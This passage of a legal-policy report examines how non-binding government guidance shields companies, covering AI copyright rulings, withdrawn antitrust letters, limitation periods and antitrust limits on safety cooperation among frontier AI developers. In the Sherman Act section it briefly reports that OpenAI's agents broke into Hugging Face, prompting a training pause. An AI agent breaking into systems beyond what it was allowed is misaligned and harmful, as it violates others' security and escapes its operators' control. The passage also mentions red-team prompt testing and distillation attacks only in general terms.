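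The nonprofits bring the claim under section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices and lets plaintiffs enforce standards found elsewhere in the law. They point to California's policies on the safe development of frontier AI, on public nuisance and on protecting computers from unauthorised access. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting its resources to counter an unlawful practice. The nonprofits say they have done this, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

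A business review letter would not have prevented this suit, because the letters cover only federal antitrust law. An FTC letter on section 5 would be closer to the subject but would bind at most the FTC. California recognises a safe harbour under section 17200, but only if another law actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. An agency's statement that it does not intend to sue does neither. To stop the case, the companies would need an act of Congress that overrides state law, or a binding federal rule made under power Congress delegated.

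The nonprofits may still lose, because a judge might doubt that a court can supervise research at five companies, or might want proof of a closer link between future models and present harm. But the companies will have to defend the case, and their own statements are part of the evidence. The complaint quotes a filing that Anthropic made with the SEC two days before the complaint, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

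### Following guidance as evidence of care

People injured by a product usually sue under tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm. Federal agencies have sometimes argued that their approval of a product should bar such suits. In 2006 the FDA wrote, in the introduction to a new regulation, that its approval of a drug's label overrode conflicting state-law claims. The Supreme Court considered that view in Wyeth v. Levine (2009). Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, had lost her forearm after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug by a method that carried a risk of gangrene. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but a jury found its warning too weak and awarded her $7.4 million.

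The justices upheld the verdict by six votes to three. The majority gave the FDA's statement no weight, partly because the agency had not let the states comment on it and had abandoned its long-held position without a reasonable explanation.

An agency's decision to leave a danger unregulated gives a company even less protection. In 1990 the Coast Guard decided not to require guards on boat propellers. A propeller later killed a woman who had fallen from a motorboat, and in Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine (2002) the Supreme Court unanimously allowed her husband to sue the engine's manufacturer.

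A company that has followed official guidance can still cite this in its defence. In a negligence case, the jury decides whether the company took reasonable care, and an expert witness can explain that officials who studied the danger recommended the steps the company took. In a product liability case, the same evidence can suggest that the design was reasonable. Compliance can also persuade a judge or jury not to award punitive damages, the extra sums that punish especially bad conduct.

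Compliance is rarely a complete defence, though, even when the standard is a binding regulation. Under the American Law Institute's widely used 1998 summary of product liability law, a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the danger the regulation addresses. A company that complied can present its compliance as evidence, but the jury can still find the product defective. Courts generally treat regulations as minimum standards, and they are unlikely to treat voluntary guidance as a maximum. The court in the 1932 tugboat case likewise declined to treat an industry's customs as a maximum.

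A few states go further. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if it complied with a mandatory federal safety standard for the relevant risk. The injured person can rebut the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the government. Because the standard must be mandatory, a developer that followed voluntary testing guidance from the Commerce Department would not qualify.

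Suppose the Commerce Department recommends trying 500 types of prompt to see whether a model will help someone build a weapon. A runs all 500 and the model refuses each time. If a user later gets the model to help by a method nobody had thought of, A's testing is good evidence of care. But if one of A's engineers had already reported a method outside the 500, and A released the model anyway, following the recommendation would do little to show care. The injured person's lawyer would ask why a careful company would ignore a danger it knew about because a government list left it out. A joint test could raise the same problem, since B's report might tell A about dangers the guidance did not cover.

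### The Copyright Office and AI training

Copyright cases show how judges use guidance on an important question for frontier developers, who train their models on huge numbers of books, articles and images without permission. The developers rely on fair use, a defence that allows some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. They are more inclined to excuse a "transformative" use, which gives the material a new purpose or meaning.

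The US Copyright Office registers copyrights and advises Congress. In 2023 it asked the public how copyright law applies to AI and received more than 10,000 comments. On May 9, 2025, it released its conclusions on AI training in a "pre-publication version" of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Office offered courts and policymakers a framework but declined to give an opinion on particular cases.

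The Office thought training a model on a large and diverse dataset would often be transformative, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025). But it thought using "vast troves" of copyrighted works commercially to produce competing content went beyond fair use, especially if the developer obtained the works illegally. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Third Report on AI and Copyright* (2025) quotes this as the main conclusion. The Office considered non-commercial research that does not reproduce the works much more likely to be fair.

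Few dispute that a model that reproduces a novel can take sales from it. The Copyright Office's most contested argument is that a model can also cause legally relevant harm by "diluting" the market for the works it was trained on, even if none of its output closely resembles a particular work. If AI users publish thousands of romance novels, for instance, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written romances the model was trained on. The Office acknowledged that this argument was "uncharted territory". Meta and other commenters had argued that copyright law protects authors from copies of their work but not from new competitors in the same genre.

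The Office also counted lost licence fees as harm. This argument risks being circular, because authors can charge for training only if training without a licence is illegal, so the Office limited it to licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. It saw such markets among news publishers, record companies and stock-photo libraries, but doubted that one could develop for scattered material such as online reviews.

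In Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org (2020), the Supreme Court said that the Copyright Office's manual on registering copyrights deserved Skidmore weight at most, and then declined to follow it. The Office's expertise and long public inquiry strengthen the case for giving weight to its AI training report, but the report's dilution argument had little precedent behind it, and the Office still hasn't issued a final version. President Trump's administration dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, just after the report's release, but she remains in the post under a court order that the Supreme Court declined to suspend on June 30, 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026) argues that formal publication could make the report more persuasive to courts.

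In 2025 a lawyer told TechTarget (*AI copyright suits to be affected by copyright office stance*) that parties would "surely" cite the Copyright Office's report in most AI copyright cases. So far no court has treated the report as settling a fair-use question, and judges who agree with parts of it have based their conclusions on their own reading of the law.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within seven weeks of the Copyright Office releasing its report. On June 23, 2025, in Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. He rejected the argument that AI output could dilute the market for the books, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to competing books. Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria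 ruled for Meta but warned that dilution could defeat fair use in a case with better evidence. The thirteen authors suing Meta had offered no meaningful evidence of it, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Chhabria also rejected the claim for lost licence fees, which the Office would have allowed in some markets.

The Justice Department then disagreed with the Copyright Office on several points. On September 1, 2026, it filed a statement of interest in the combined copyright suits against OpenAI in New York. Such a statement sets out the government's view in a case between other parties. The department argued that training on copyrighted text is highly transformative and that competition from AI-written works is not a legal harm unless those works copy or replace the originals. Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright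 Litigation* (2026) notes that the filing does not bind the court. A judge therefore has conflicting views from two federal agencies and no consistent government position. The Copyright Office has the stronger claim to expertise in copyright, while the Justice Department was writing as an advocate in a pending case.

ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw, a rival legal database, and was appealing a ruling that this was not fair use. Within days of the Justice Department's statement, ROSS sent it to the Third Circuit as new authority, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *ROSS Intelligence informs Third Circuit of United States’ Statement of Interest* (2026). On September 29 the court ruled against ROSS. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* reports that the court addressed the government's view in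 a footnote, saying the department's concerns did not apply to a tool that cannot generate original text. The court did count lost licence fees as harm, which is close to the Copyright Office's position.

| | Is training transformative? | What if the copies were pirated? | Does dilution count as harm? | Do lost licence fees count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright Office, May 2025 | Often | Weighs against fair use | Yes | Yes, where a market exists or is likely |
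| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June 2025 | Yes | Keeping a pirated library was not fair use | No | No |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, June 2025 | Yes | Did not defeat fair use for training | Possibly, with evidence | No |
| Justice Department, September 2026 | Yes, highly | Separate question | No | Courts should not require licences for all training |
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, September 2026 | Barely, for a tool that does not generate text | Did not arise | Did not arise, because the products competed directly | Yes |

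The next important ruling will probably come in the New York cases, where OpenAI asked the judge on September 4 to declare its training on news articles fair use. If the judge disagrees, the Justice Department's support will not protect the company from paying the publishers.

Non-binding guidance could still affect how much a developer pays in damages. Copyright law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* covered about 482,000 works, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). The legal maximum for that many works is about $14.5 billion without wilfulness and $72.3 billion with it. A developer that trained its models after the Justice Department called training fair use could argue that it honestly believed it was acting lawfully. The argument would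 be much weaker for works copied before September 2026, because until then the only detailed federal guidance was the Copyright Office's warning.

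## When guidance is withdrawn

If a developer trains its models relying on the Justice Department's view of fair use, the department may change that view before a court rules. Agencies can usually withdraw guidance as easily as they issue it. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that an agency need not invite public comment before reversing its own interpretation of a rule.

Agencies often withdraw guidance by announcement, effective the same day. They may also replace it with a new position. In 1998 the SEC reversed the policy behind the Cracker Barrel letter, and companies could no longer count on excluding shareholder proposals about employment discrimination.

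Guidance can also stop protecting a company without any official action. A business review letter no longer helps a company that has departed from the plan it described, and the company may not notice the change. The Antitrust Division's letter programme was inactive between 2021 and July 2026, so during that time a company whose plans no longer matched its letter was unlikely to get a written answer on whether the letter still applied.

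The protection that remains for past conduct depends on the type of guidance. The FTC's promise about good-faith reliance and most statutory reliance defences survive withdrawal, but the holder of a business review letter has only due-process defences and the Antitrust Division's record of restraint in enforcement.

### A letter that lasted 39 years

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) advises pension funds and other large investors on how to vote their shares at company meetings. The business carried an antitrust risk from the start, because the same investors own shares in rival companies. If one adviser told them all to vote for lower output, it could coordinate the rivals through their shareholders, an arrangement lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

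The Antitrust Division told ISS in a 1987 letter that it had "no current intention" to sue. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Withdraws 1987 Business Review Letter Issued to ISS* (2026) explains that the Division based this on its understanding that ISS would advise only on corporate governance, such as the election of directors, and not on business decisions such as production or sales. The Division also understood that ISS would help pension managers, who have a legal duty to their beneficiaries, to vote competently.

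The Division withdrew the letter on August 5, 2026, four weeks after inviting companies to ask for new ones. The Department of Justice gave two reasons. First, ISS now also sold consulting services to companies, which the Division considered advice on corporate operations. Second, ISS and its rival Glass Lewis control more than 90 percent of the market for voting advice, and the Division now saw "significant competition concerns" in that concentration. ISS replied that a firewall separates its voting advice from its consulting business.

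The 1987 letter had never covered consulting, so the Division could have sued over the consulting without withdrawing the letter. This suggests that the Division's change of view mattered more. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered the Attorney General and the FTC to investigate firms like ISS, partly over their support for diversity and environmental proposals. Several states were already suing ISS. But the Division had already raised concerns about competition in the industry in 2020.

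The withdrawal clears the way for an investigation, but it was not a finding that ISS broke the law, as Gerking, Folio and colleagues point out in *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny*. Paul, Weiss thinks a letter nearly 40 years old may have given ISS only minimal comfort anyway. The withdrawal could matter more in the state cases, where ISS might once have shown the judges a federal letter that found its plan acceptable. Its opponents can now respond that the letter has been withdrawn.

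### Guidelines withdrawn without replacement

The withdrawn letter to ISS concerned that company's own business, whereas withdrawing a general policy statement removes protection from many companies at once, including some the agency has never heard of.

On February 3, 2023, the Justice Department withdrew three antitrust policy statements on health care, dating from 1993, 1996 and 2011. They included a safety zone for surveys of prices and wages. To qualify, a survey had to be run by an independent party, use data more than three months old, and include at least five providers, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any figure. Companies in other industries had borrowed these limits for their own surveys.

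The Justice Department considered its health care antitrust policy statements "overly permissive on certain subjects, such as information sharing", according to the American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements*. It told companies to look instead to its recent enforcement actions. The Forum, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, called this insufficient. The FTC did not withdraw the statements until July, so for five months only the FTC still offered assurance for hospital surveys within the old limits.

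That withdrawal helped to undermine the 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the agencies withdrew on December 11, 2024, partly because the guidelines relied on policy statements the agencies had already abandoned. The agencies also cited newer court decisions, outdated methods of analysis and the guidelines' failure to address technologies such as AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), they were worried about "creating safe harbors that have no basis in antitrust statutes". In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2024), Bedoya defended the withdrawal as necessary because the advice was out of date, and noted that the agencies' explanation was one page long.

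Bedoya had a point, since a company that follows guidelines that no longer match court decisions can lose a private lawsuit. But the agencies could have corrected the outdated parts or published a replacement first. They withdrew the guidelines 40 days before a new president took office, and 14 months passed before the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public whether new guidance was needed.

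The withdrawal did not make any collaboration illegal, and courts still applied the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. But companies lost a cheap way to check their legal position. In November 2024, two companies with small market shares only had to check them against the 20 percent limit. A month later, they needed a lawyer's opinion on the case law. The agencies gave existing collaborations no transition period.

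It is less clear that the old safety zones allowed much harm. The Justice Department sued Agri Stats, which compiles data for meat producers, over an information exchange that allegedly helped them raise prices. The American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* argues that the exchange probably fell outside the 1996 safety zone. If so, the department could have brought the case with the zone still in place.

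### Limitation periods and the next president

Withdrawing a promise matters most while someone can still bring a case over what a company did under it. Limitation periods, the legal deadlines for bringing a case, are often longer than a presidential term. The table shows the main deadlines for a joint test that A and B run on March 1, 2027. The next president takes office on January 20, 2029.

| Case | Usual time limit | Deadline for a test on March 1, 2027 |
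|---|---|---|
| Federal prosecution under the Sherman Act or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | 5 years | March 2032 |
| Federal civil penalties | 5 years | March 2032 |
| Antitrust damages, for private plaintiffs or states | 4 years | March 2031 |
| California unfair-competition claim | 4 years | March 2031 |
| Private suit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | 2 years from the act or from discovery of the damage | March 2029 or later |
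| Justice Department suit for an antitrust injunction | None | None |

Prosecutors appointed by the next president would have more than three years to charge A and B over that test. Even if the companies had run it on the first day of a four-year term, prosecutors could bring charges throughout the first year of the next term.

A continuing agreement extends the period further, because the five-year limit for charging a criminal conspiracy starts when the conspiracy ends. If A and B tested each other's models under a single agreement from March 2027 to March 2030, and a court later judged that agreement criminal, prosecutors could charge them until March 2035, eight years after the first test. A federal antitrust case also suspends the time limit for private lawsuits until a year after the case ends, so a change in federal enforcement policy can give customers more time to sue.

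There is no fixed deadline for seeking an injunction, because injunctions are meant to stop a present or threatened harm. In 1949 the government sued the chemical company du Pont over shares in General Motors that it had bought three decades earlier, and in 1957 the Supreme Court allowed the case. The Justice Department's guide to business review letters cites that decision, along with a 1962 ruling that a "present intention not to take action" does not give future immunity.

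The earlier calculation put the chance of a Justice Department case at 0.5 percent with a favourable letter, on the assumption that the Division would very rarely change its mind. If there is instead a one-in-four chance that a later administration withdraws the letter, and the Division is then as likely to sue over past tests as if it had never sent one (5 percent), the chance of a case rises to 1.25 percent. The expected cost rises from $2 million to $5 million. Without a letter it was $20 million, so a letter with a one-in-four chance of withdrawal still removes three-quarters of the expected cost.

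### The TikTok letters

In 2025 the Justice Department tried to write a promise not to enforce the TikTok law that would still hold under later administrations. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. From January 19, app stores and hosting companies that kept carrying TikTok faced civil penalties of up to $5,000 per user. President Trump told the department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and later extended the pause.

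A presidential order to delay enforcement of a law does not cancel the penalties for violating it. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores in January and restored it in February, after Attorney General Pamela Bondi wrote to them. She wrote to them again on April 5. The letters in the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025) state that each company "has committed no violation of the Act" and may keep serving TikTok without incurring legal liability.

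In the letters to Apple and Google, Bondi added that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them for the period up to June 19. The letters of the same date to Amazon, Microsoft, Akamai, Fastly and Digital Realty do not contain that promise, although the same law applied to those companies. The public first saw the letters in July, after a freedom-of-information request.

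Bondi based the promise on the Attorney General's authority over all federal litigation, including the power to settle claims in ways that limit later administrations. The argument has some force, because a new administration cannot normally reopen a valid settlement. But a settlement usually ends a dispute about something that has already happened, and each side gives something up. The letters mention no lawsuit and require nothing in return, and when Bondi signed them, the period they covered still had 75 days to run.

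Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, calls such promises legally shaky and thinks they would probably not bind a future administration. He objects even more strongly to Bondi's other claim, that the Act is "properly read" not to interfere with the president's powers over foreign affairs. The Act allows only one 90-day extension, tied to a sale of the app, which leaves little room for Bondi's reading.

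That dispute would matter if a later Attorney General sued. Under *Cox v. Louisiana*, people may rely on an official who interprets a vague law but not on one who waives a clear law. Bondi presented the letters as interpretation. If the Act is as clear as Rozenshtein says, a judge could treat them as a waiver and find that large companies with expert lawyers should have known not to rely on them. But the only official with power to enforce the Act had told named companies in writing that their conduct was lawful. That is a much firmer assurance than a business review letter, and a judge might well think it unfair to punish anyone who trusted it.

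No court has decided the question. Under the usual five-year limit on federal civil penalties, the government could sue over the first day's violations until January 2030, a year into the next presidency. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum penalty for an app store that served them all was $850 billion. A court is unlikely to impose anything close to that, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would be an expected cost of $850 million, which may be why Apple and Google wanted the promise in writing.

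### Whether a court can review a withdrawal

A company that has relied on guidance can also challenge its withdrawal. The leading case concerns immigration. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security used a memorandum, without notice and comment, to create a programme that postponed the deportation of people who had come to the United States illegally as children and made them eligible to work. About 700,000 people were enrolled when the department announced in 2017 that it would end the programme because the Attorney General had concluded that it was unlawful.

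In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court voted five to four to set aside the department's decision to end Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to overturn agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious", which includes action without an adequate explanation. The department had not considered keeping DACA's protection from deportation while ending the benefits that came with it. It had also ignored people's reliance on the programme when they started degrees, careers and businesses.

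The government answered that nobody should have relied on a memorandum that conferred no rights and protected people for only two years at a time. The majority thought those facts might well weaken the reliance, but that the department had to weigh it before withdrawing the memorandum. The department could then have decided that other interests mattered more, or given people longer to rearrange their lives. An agency must therefore consider reliance, but if it does so properly it may still withdraw its guidance.

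A and B might not be able to rely on *Regents* at all. *Heckler v. Chaney* generally keeps courts from reviewing a decision not to enforce the law, and the government argued in *Regents* that a decision to end a non-enforcement policy should also be unreviewable. The majority did not decide that question because the immigration programme, unlike a business review letter, also provided benefits.

Three years later, a federal appeals court went further in a case about PredictIt, an online market where people bet small sums on political events. A New Zealand university set up the market for research. In 2014 staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sent the university a no-action letter that let the market run without registration. Among other conditions, the market had to remain non-profit, and no trader could invest more than $850 in a contract. In August 2022 the staff withdrew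 the letter. They wrote that the university had broken the letter's terms, without saying which ones, and told it to close all outstanding contracts by the following February.

Traders, academics and companies that worked with the market sued, though the university did not. The Fifth Circuit ruled two to one that they were likely to win and ordered a preliminary injunction. Duncan's opinion in *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2023) treats the no-action letter as a kind of licence, because its purpose was to permit the market to operate. Under the CFTC's regulation, the recipient "may rely" on such a letter, so withdrawing it had legal consequences that a court could review. *Chaney* did not apply, because nobody was asking the court to make the agency enforce anything.

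The withdrawal then failed easily because the staff had given no reasons for it. They sent a fuller explanation in March 2023, after the judges had heard the case, but Duncan refused to let the agency justify its decision afterward. The new explanation also did not show why the staff could not let existing contracts run to their natural end.

The decision is a weak precedent. Judge Ho, who supplied the second vote, acknowledged that it conflicted with rulings in other circuits and wrote that the court did not need to decide the question yet. Judge Graves dissented, reasoning that the letter bound only the staff who wrote it and that the Commission could have sued at any time. The case settled. According to PredictIt (2025), a Texas court entered final judgment in its favour on July 22, 2025, and the CFTC amended the letter. The plaintiffs had kept the market open for two and a half years,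 and in September 2025 its operator received full exchange and clearing licences.

A and B could try the same argument, because the Justice Department's regulation also uses the word "rely". It provides that a company "may rely upon only a written business review letter". The head of the Antitrust Division or a delegate signs that letter, so the objection that it records only the views of junior staff would be weaker than it was in *Clarke*. But the regulation reserves the Division's freedom to sue more plainly than the CFTC's regulation does. Even if A and B won, a court could restore the letter only until the Division explained itself, and the restored letter would not prevent a lawsuit.

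Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* warns that rulings like *Clarke* could hurt the companies they seem to help. If agencies cannot easily withdraw letters, they may issue fewer of them, or cut them to a bare statement with more disclaimers. The worst of this has not happened so far. The CFTC amended PredictIt's letter and did not stop issuing letters, and the Antitrust Division relaunched its programme three years after the decision. Political change has probably done more damage. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau created its no-action programme under President Obama, strengthened it under President Trump and ended it under President Biden.

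### What makes a letter last

These cases suggest that A and B should describe their plan narrowly enough for the Division to approve it and broadly enough to survive ordinary changes. A letter that covers only two named models will be useless within months. A request could cover each new model if it described the kinds of test, who sees the results and what information the companies will never exchange. The Division could still say later that a model had become so capable that the old analysis no longer applied, much as it did with ISS's market share.

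Developers would also need to keep their operations consistent with what they told the regulator. CFTC staff accused the university behind PredictIt of handing control of the market to a for-profit company, contrary to its original promise. According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Modifies Relief for Academic Prediction Market*, the 2025 settlement dealt with this by letting an American non-profit consortium take over, and it also removed a limit of 5,000 traders per contract. The university might have avoided the dispute by asking for those changes before it needed them. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued to Institutional Shareholder Services* (2026) describes a business review letter as "limited and time-bound security" and advises companies to keep checking that their operations still match it.

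Publishing a letter makes it harder for the agency to abandon quietly, because anyone can read it and object. The TikTok letters were secret for three months, so outsiders could not test their reasoning. A and B would accept a higher risk of private suits in return for publication, as the earlier calculation showed.

Detailed reasons can also make guidance harder to withdraw. Under a 2009 Supreme Court decision, an agency that reverses a policy must explain itself more fully if its new factual findings contradict the old ones, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy. If the Division found in 2027 that shared test results do not reveal launch dates, a later Division that wanted to withdraw the letter would have to address that finding, at least if a court agreed to review the withdrawal. If the first Division had only stated its intention, the later one would have no factual finding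 to address.

Neither the ISS letter nor the PredictIt letter had an end date, and their recipients could not know when the agency would next look at them. With a three-year term, A and B would know when to apply again, and the Division would have less reason to act in between. The term should apply only to new tests. Because prosecutors have five years to bring a case, A and B would also need a promise that tests run during the term stay protected after it ends. The Justice Department could add such a promise, like the FTC's, by amending its own regulation, without asking Congress.

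## Antitrust guidance for safety cooperation between AI companies

A and B would be asking the Antitrust Division for something new. As of early December 2026, neither US antitrust agency appears to have published guidance on safety cooperation between AI companies, and no business review letter on the subject has come to light. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested for years that antitrust concerns hinder such cooperation. For now, A and B's lawyers have to reason from court decisions about other industries.

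### When safety cooperation breaks the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a company that slows down on its own does not violate it. Holland & Knight recounts that OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. That decision alone raised no problem under section 1. If OpenAI and Anthropic had promised each other to pause, a court would have had to decide whether the promise was an unreasonable restraint of trade.

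Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. As the Supreme Court described it in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies must then show that it also benefits competition, for example by producing a better product. If they do, the plaintiff may still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

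If A's customers challenged the joint test, they would have to prove that it raised prices or slowed improvement. A and B would answer that each had fixed dangerous faults before release. The customers might reply that an independent tester could have found the same faults without showing a rival anything. Such cases are slow and expensive, and plaintiffs lose most of them.

Other agreements are illegal per se, which means that a court condemns them without examining their effects. These are mainly agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. The Supreme Court explained in a 1984 case about college football broadcasts that courts do this because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high" (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). But the Court applied the rule of reason in that case, because college teams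 cannot stage a competition without agreeing on some rules.

Good motives do not make an agreement of this kind lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that bidding on price would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and that an industry could not ask judges for an exception.

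In 1990 the Court ruled similarly against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. It held the boycott illegal per se, although the lawyers argued that better pay would mean a better defence for their clients. The subscribers who sued four AI companies in September rely on the same idea, arguing that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

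Safety can count under the rule of reason because buyers care about it. If company A tells company B about a way to trick B's model and B fixes the fault, customers get a better model and the companies keep competing. If A and B agree that nobody should have a more capable model this year, they take a choice away from customers for the customers' own good, as the engineers did in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. Most proposals for cooperation fall between these two examples.

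### Sharing threat data

Companies take the least antitrust risk when they warn one another about attacks, misuse and weaknesses in their models. Much of the recent debate concerns adversarial distillation. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, reports that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A company that spots such a campaign could tell its rivals how the accounts behaved and which networks they used.

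The agencies dealt with a similar problem in their 2014 statement on cyber threat data. They had found that companies were reluctant to share such data, especially with competitors, because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. They said that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The Antitrust Division had already cleared one such exchange in 2000, in a business review letter to a research institute for the electricity industry. Competitors can learn almost nothing about each other's prices from technical data about an attack, and sharing it makes networks safer.

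The 2014 statement may not cover distillation, because it concerns attacks on computer networks, whereas a distiller sends ordinary questions to a model through a false account. Just Security quotes congressional testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. He said that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

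Working together to counter distillation is legally riskier for AI companies than working together to identify it. Companies that share the signs of a fake account can each still decide what to do about it. But if they agree to cut off a Chinese laboratory, a court might treat their joint refusal to deal with a rival as an illegal boycott.

A policy statement would suit this kind of cooperation well. It could list the data that companies may share, such as network addresses, behaviour patterns and coded versions of suspicious prompts, and exclude prices, product plans and the details of genuine customers. Any company could rely on it immediately, including start-ups outside the Forum. A business review letter would take too long to help with a single attack, but the Forum could ask for one to cover a permanent exchange of data.

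### Joint tests of unreleased models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators might explain this limit. That is possible, but companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to hide an unfinished product from a rival, so the exercise is weak evidence that antitrust law deters deeper testing. It does show that two rivals could test each other's models and publish the results without waiting for new guidance.

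Testing a competitor's unreleased model carries more antitrust risk than testing a released one because it gives the tester an early look at what the competitor will sell next. If that model turns out to be weak, the tester might take longer to release its own or charge more for it, even if the two companies have no agreement on timing or price. A court applying the rule of reason would weigh that harm to competition against the benefit of finding the faults that the tests caught.

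The companies can reduce the harm by limiting who sees the results. A's safety staff could send their findings to B's safety staff, and neither group would pass anything about the rival's model to the people who set prices and release dates. Each company would decide alone what to do about its own model. A policy statement could recommend these precautions in general terms.

A business review letter fits better because A and B have a definite plan and a contract that the Division can read. The Division could approve the exchange on the condition that the companies keep to those precautions. The main drawback is the wait of several months, which could be longer than the pre-release period when the test would be useful.

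### Common release standards

Companies could also agree on requirements that a model must meet before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something like this in September 2026. Holland & Knight gives the example of a model that can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate. Its developer would have to obtain particular safety certifications before developing or deploying it further.

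The legal risk depends on whether companies only share a test or also promise to act on the results. Two companies that publish a common test, and decide separately what score is good enough, have given buyers a way to compare their models. If each promises not to release a model that fails, they have agreed to limit output in some circumstances.

Just Security describes a less obvious example. A recent executive order asked developers to give the government 30 days to review new frontier models before release, though earlier reports had mentioned 90. Several companies might be willing to allow 90 days, but only if their rivals did the same. An agreement would help the government's testers, but it would also delay each company's product by another 60 days. If a statute required the 90 days, the companies would not need an agreement.

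Standards can also keep competitors out. In the early 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted to stop a widely used American electrical code from approving plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and paid for them to attend its annual meeting. The steel makers argued publicly that plastic was a fire hazard. Members rejected plastic by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel makers had no immunity from an antitrust suit.

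A policy statement could set out the usual precautions for standard-setting: anyone affected can take part, the standard is public, and each company remains free to depart from it. A business review letter could examine one organisation's procedures in detail, as the Justice Department's Antitrust Division did in 2015 for the patent policy of the IEEE, an engineering body that writes wireless networking standards. Neither would help much with a standard that members promise not to break, because a private plaintiff could still challenge that standard as an output restriction.

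### Agreements to slow development

An agreement to slow or pause development is the hardest kind to defend. The argument for one is that a company that pauses alone falls behind less careful rivals. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a letter calling on every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no laboratory paused.

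Felstead analyses a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Letting each company decide for itself whether to stop carries little legal risk but also has little effect. If the companies sign a formal agreement, a court could find it illegal per se. Each company could instead contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another company's work.

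Verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

A policy statement could promise that the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason, as Felstead recommends. But judges decide which test applies, and the promise would not bind the subscribers who have already sued. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agreed pause had a 50 percent chance of attracting a private suit, that the plaintiffs had a 60 percent chance of winning $900 million, and that defending the suit would cost $30 million. The expected cost of private suits would be $285 million, and a letter from the Justice Department could not reduce it by much.

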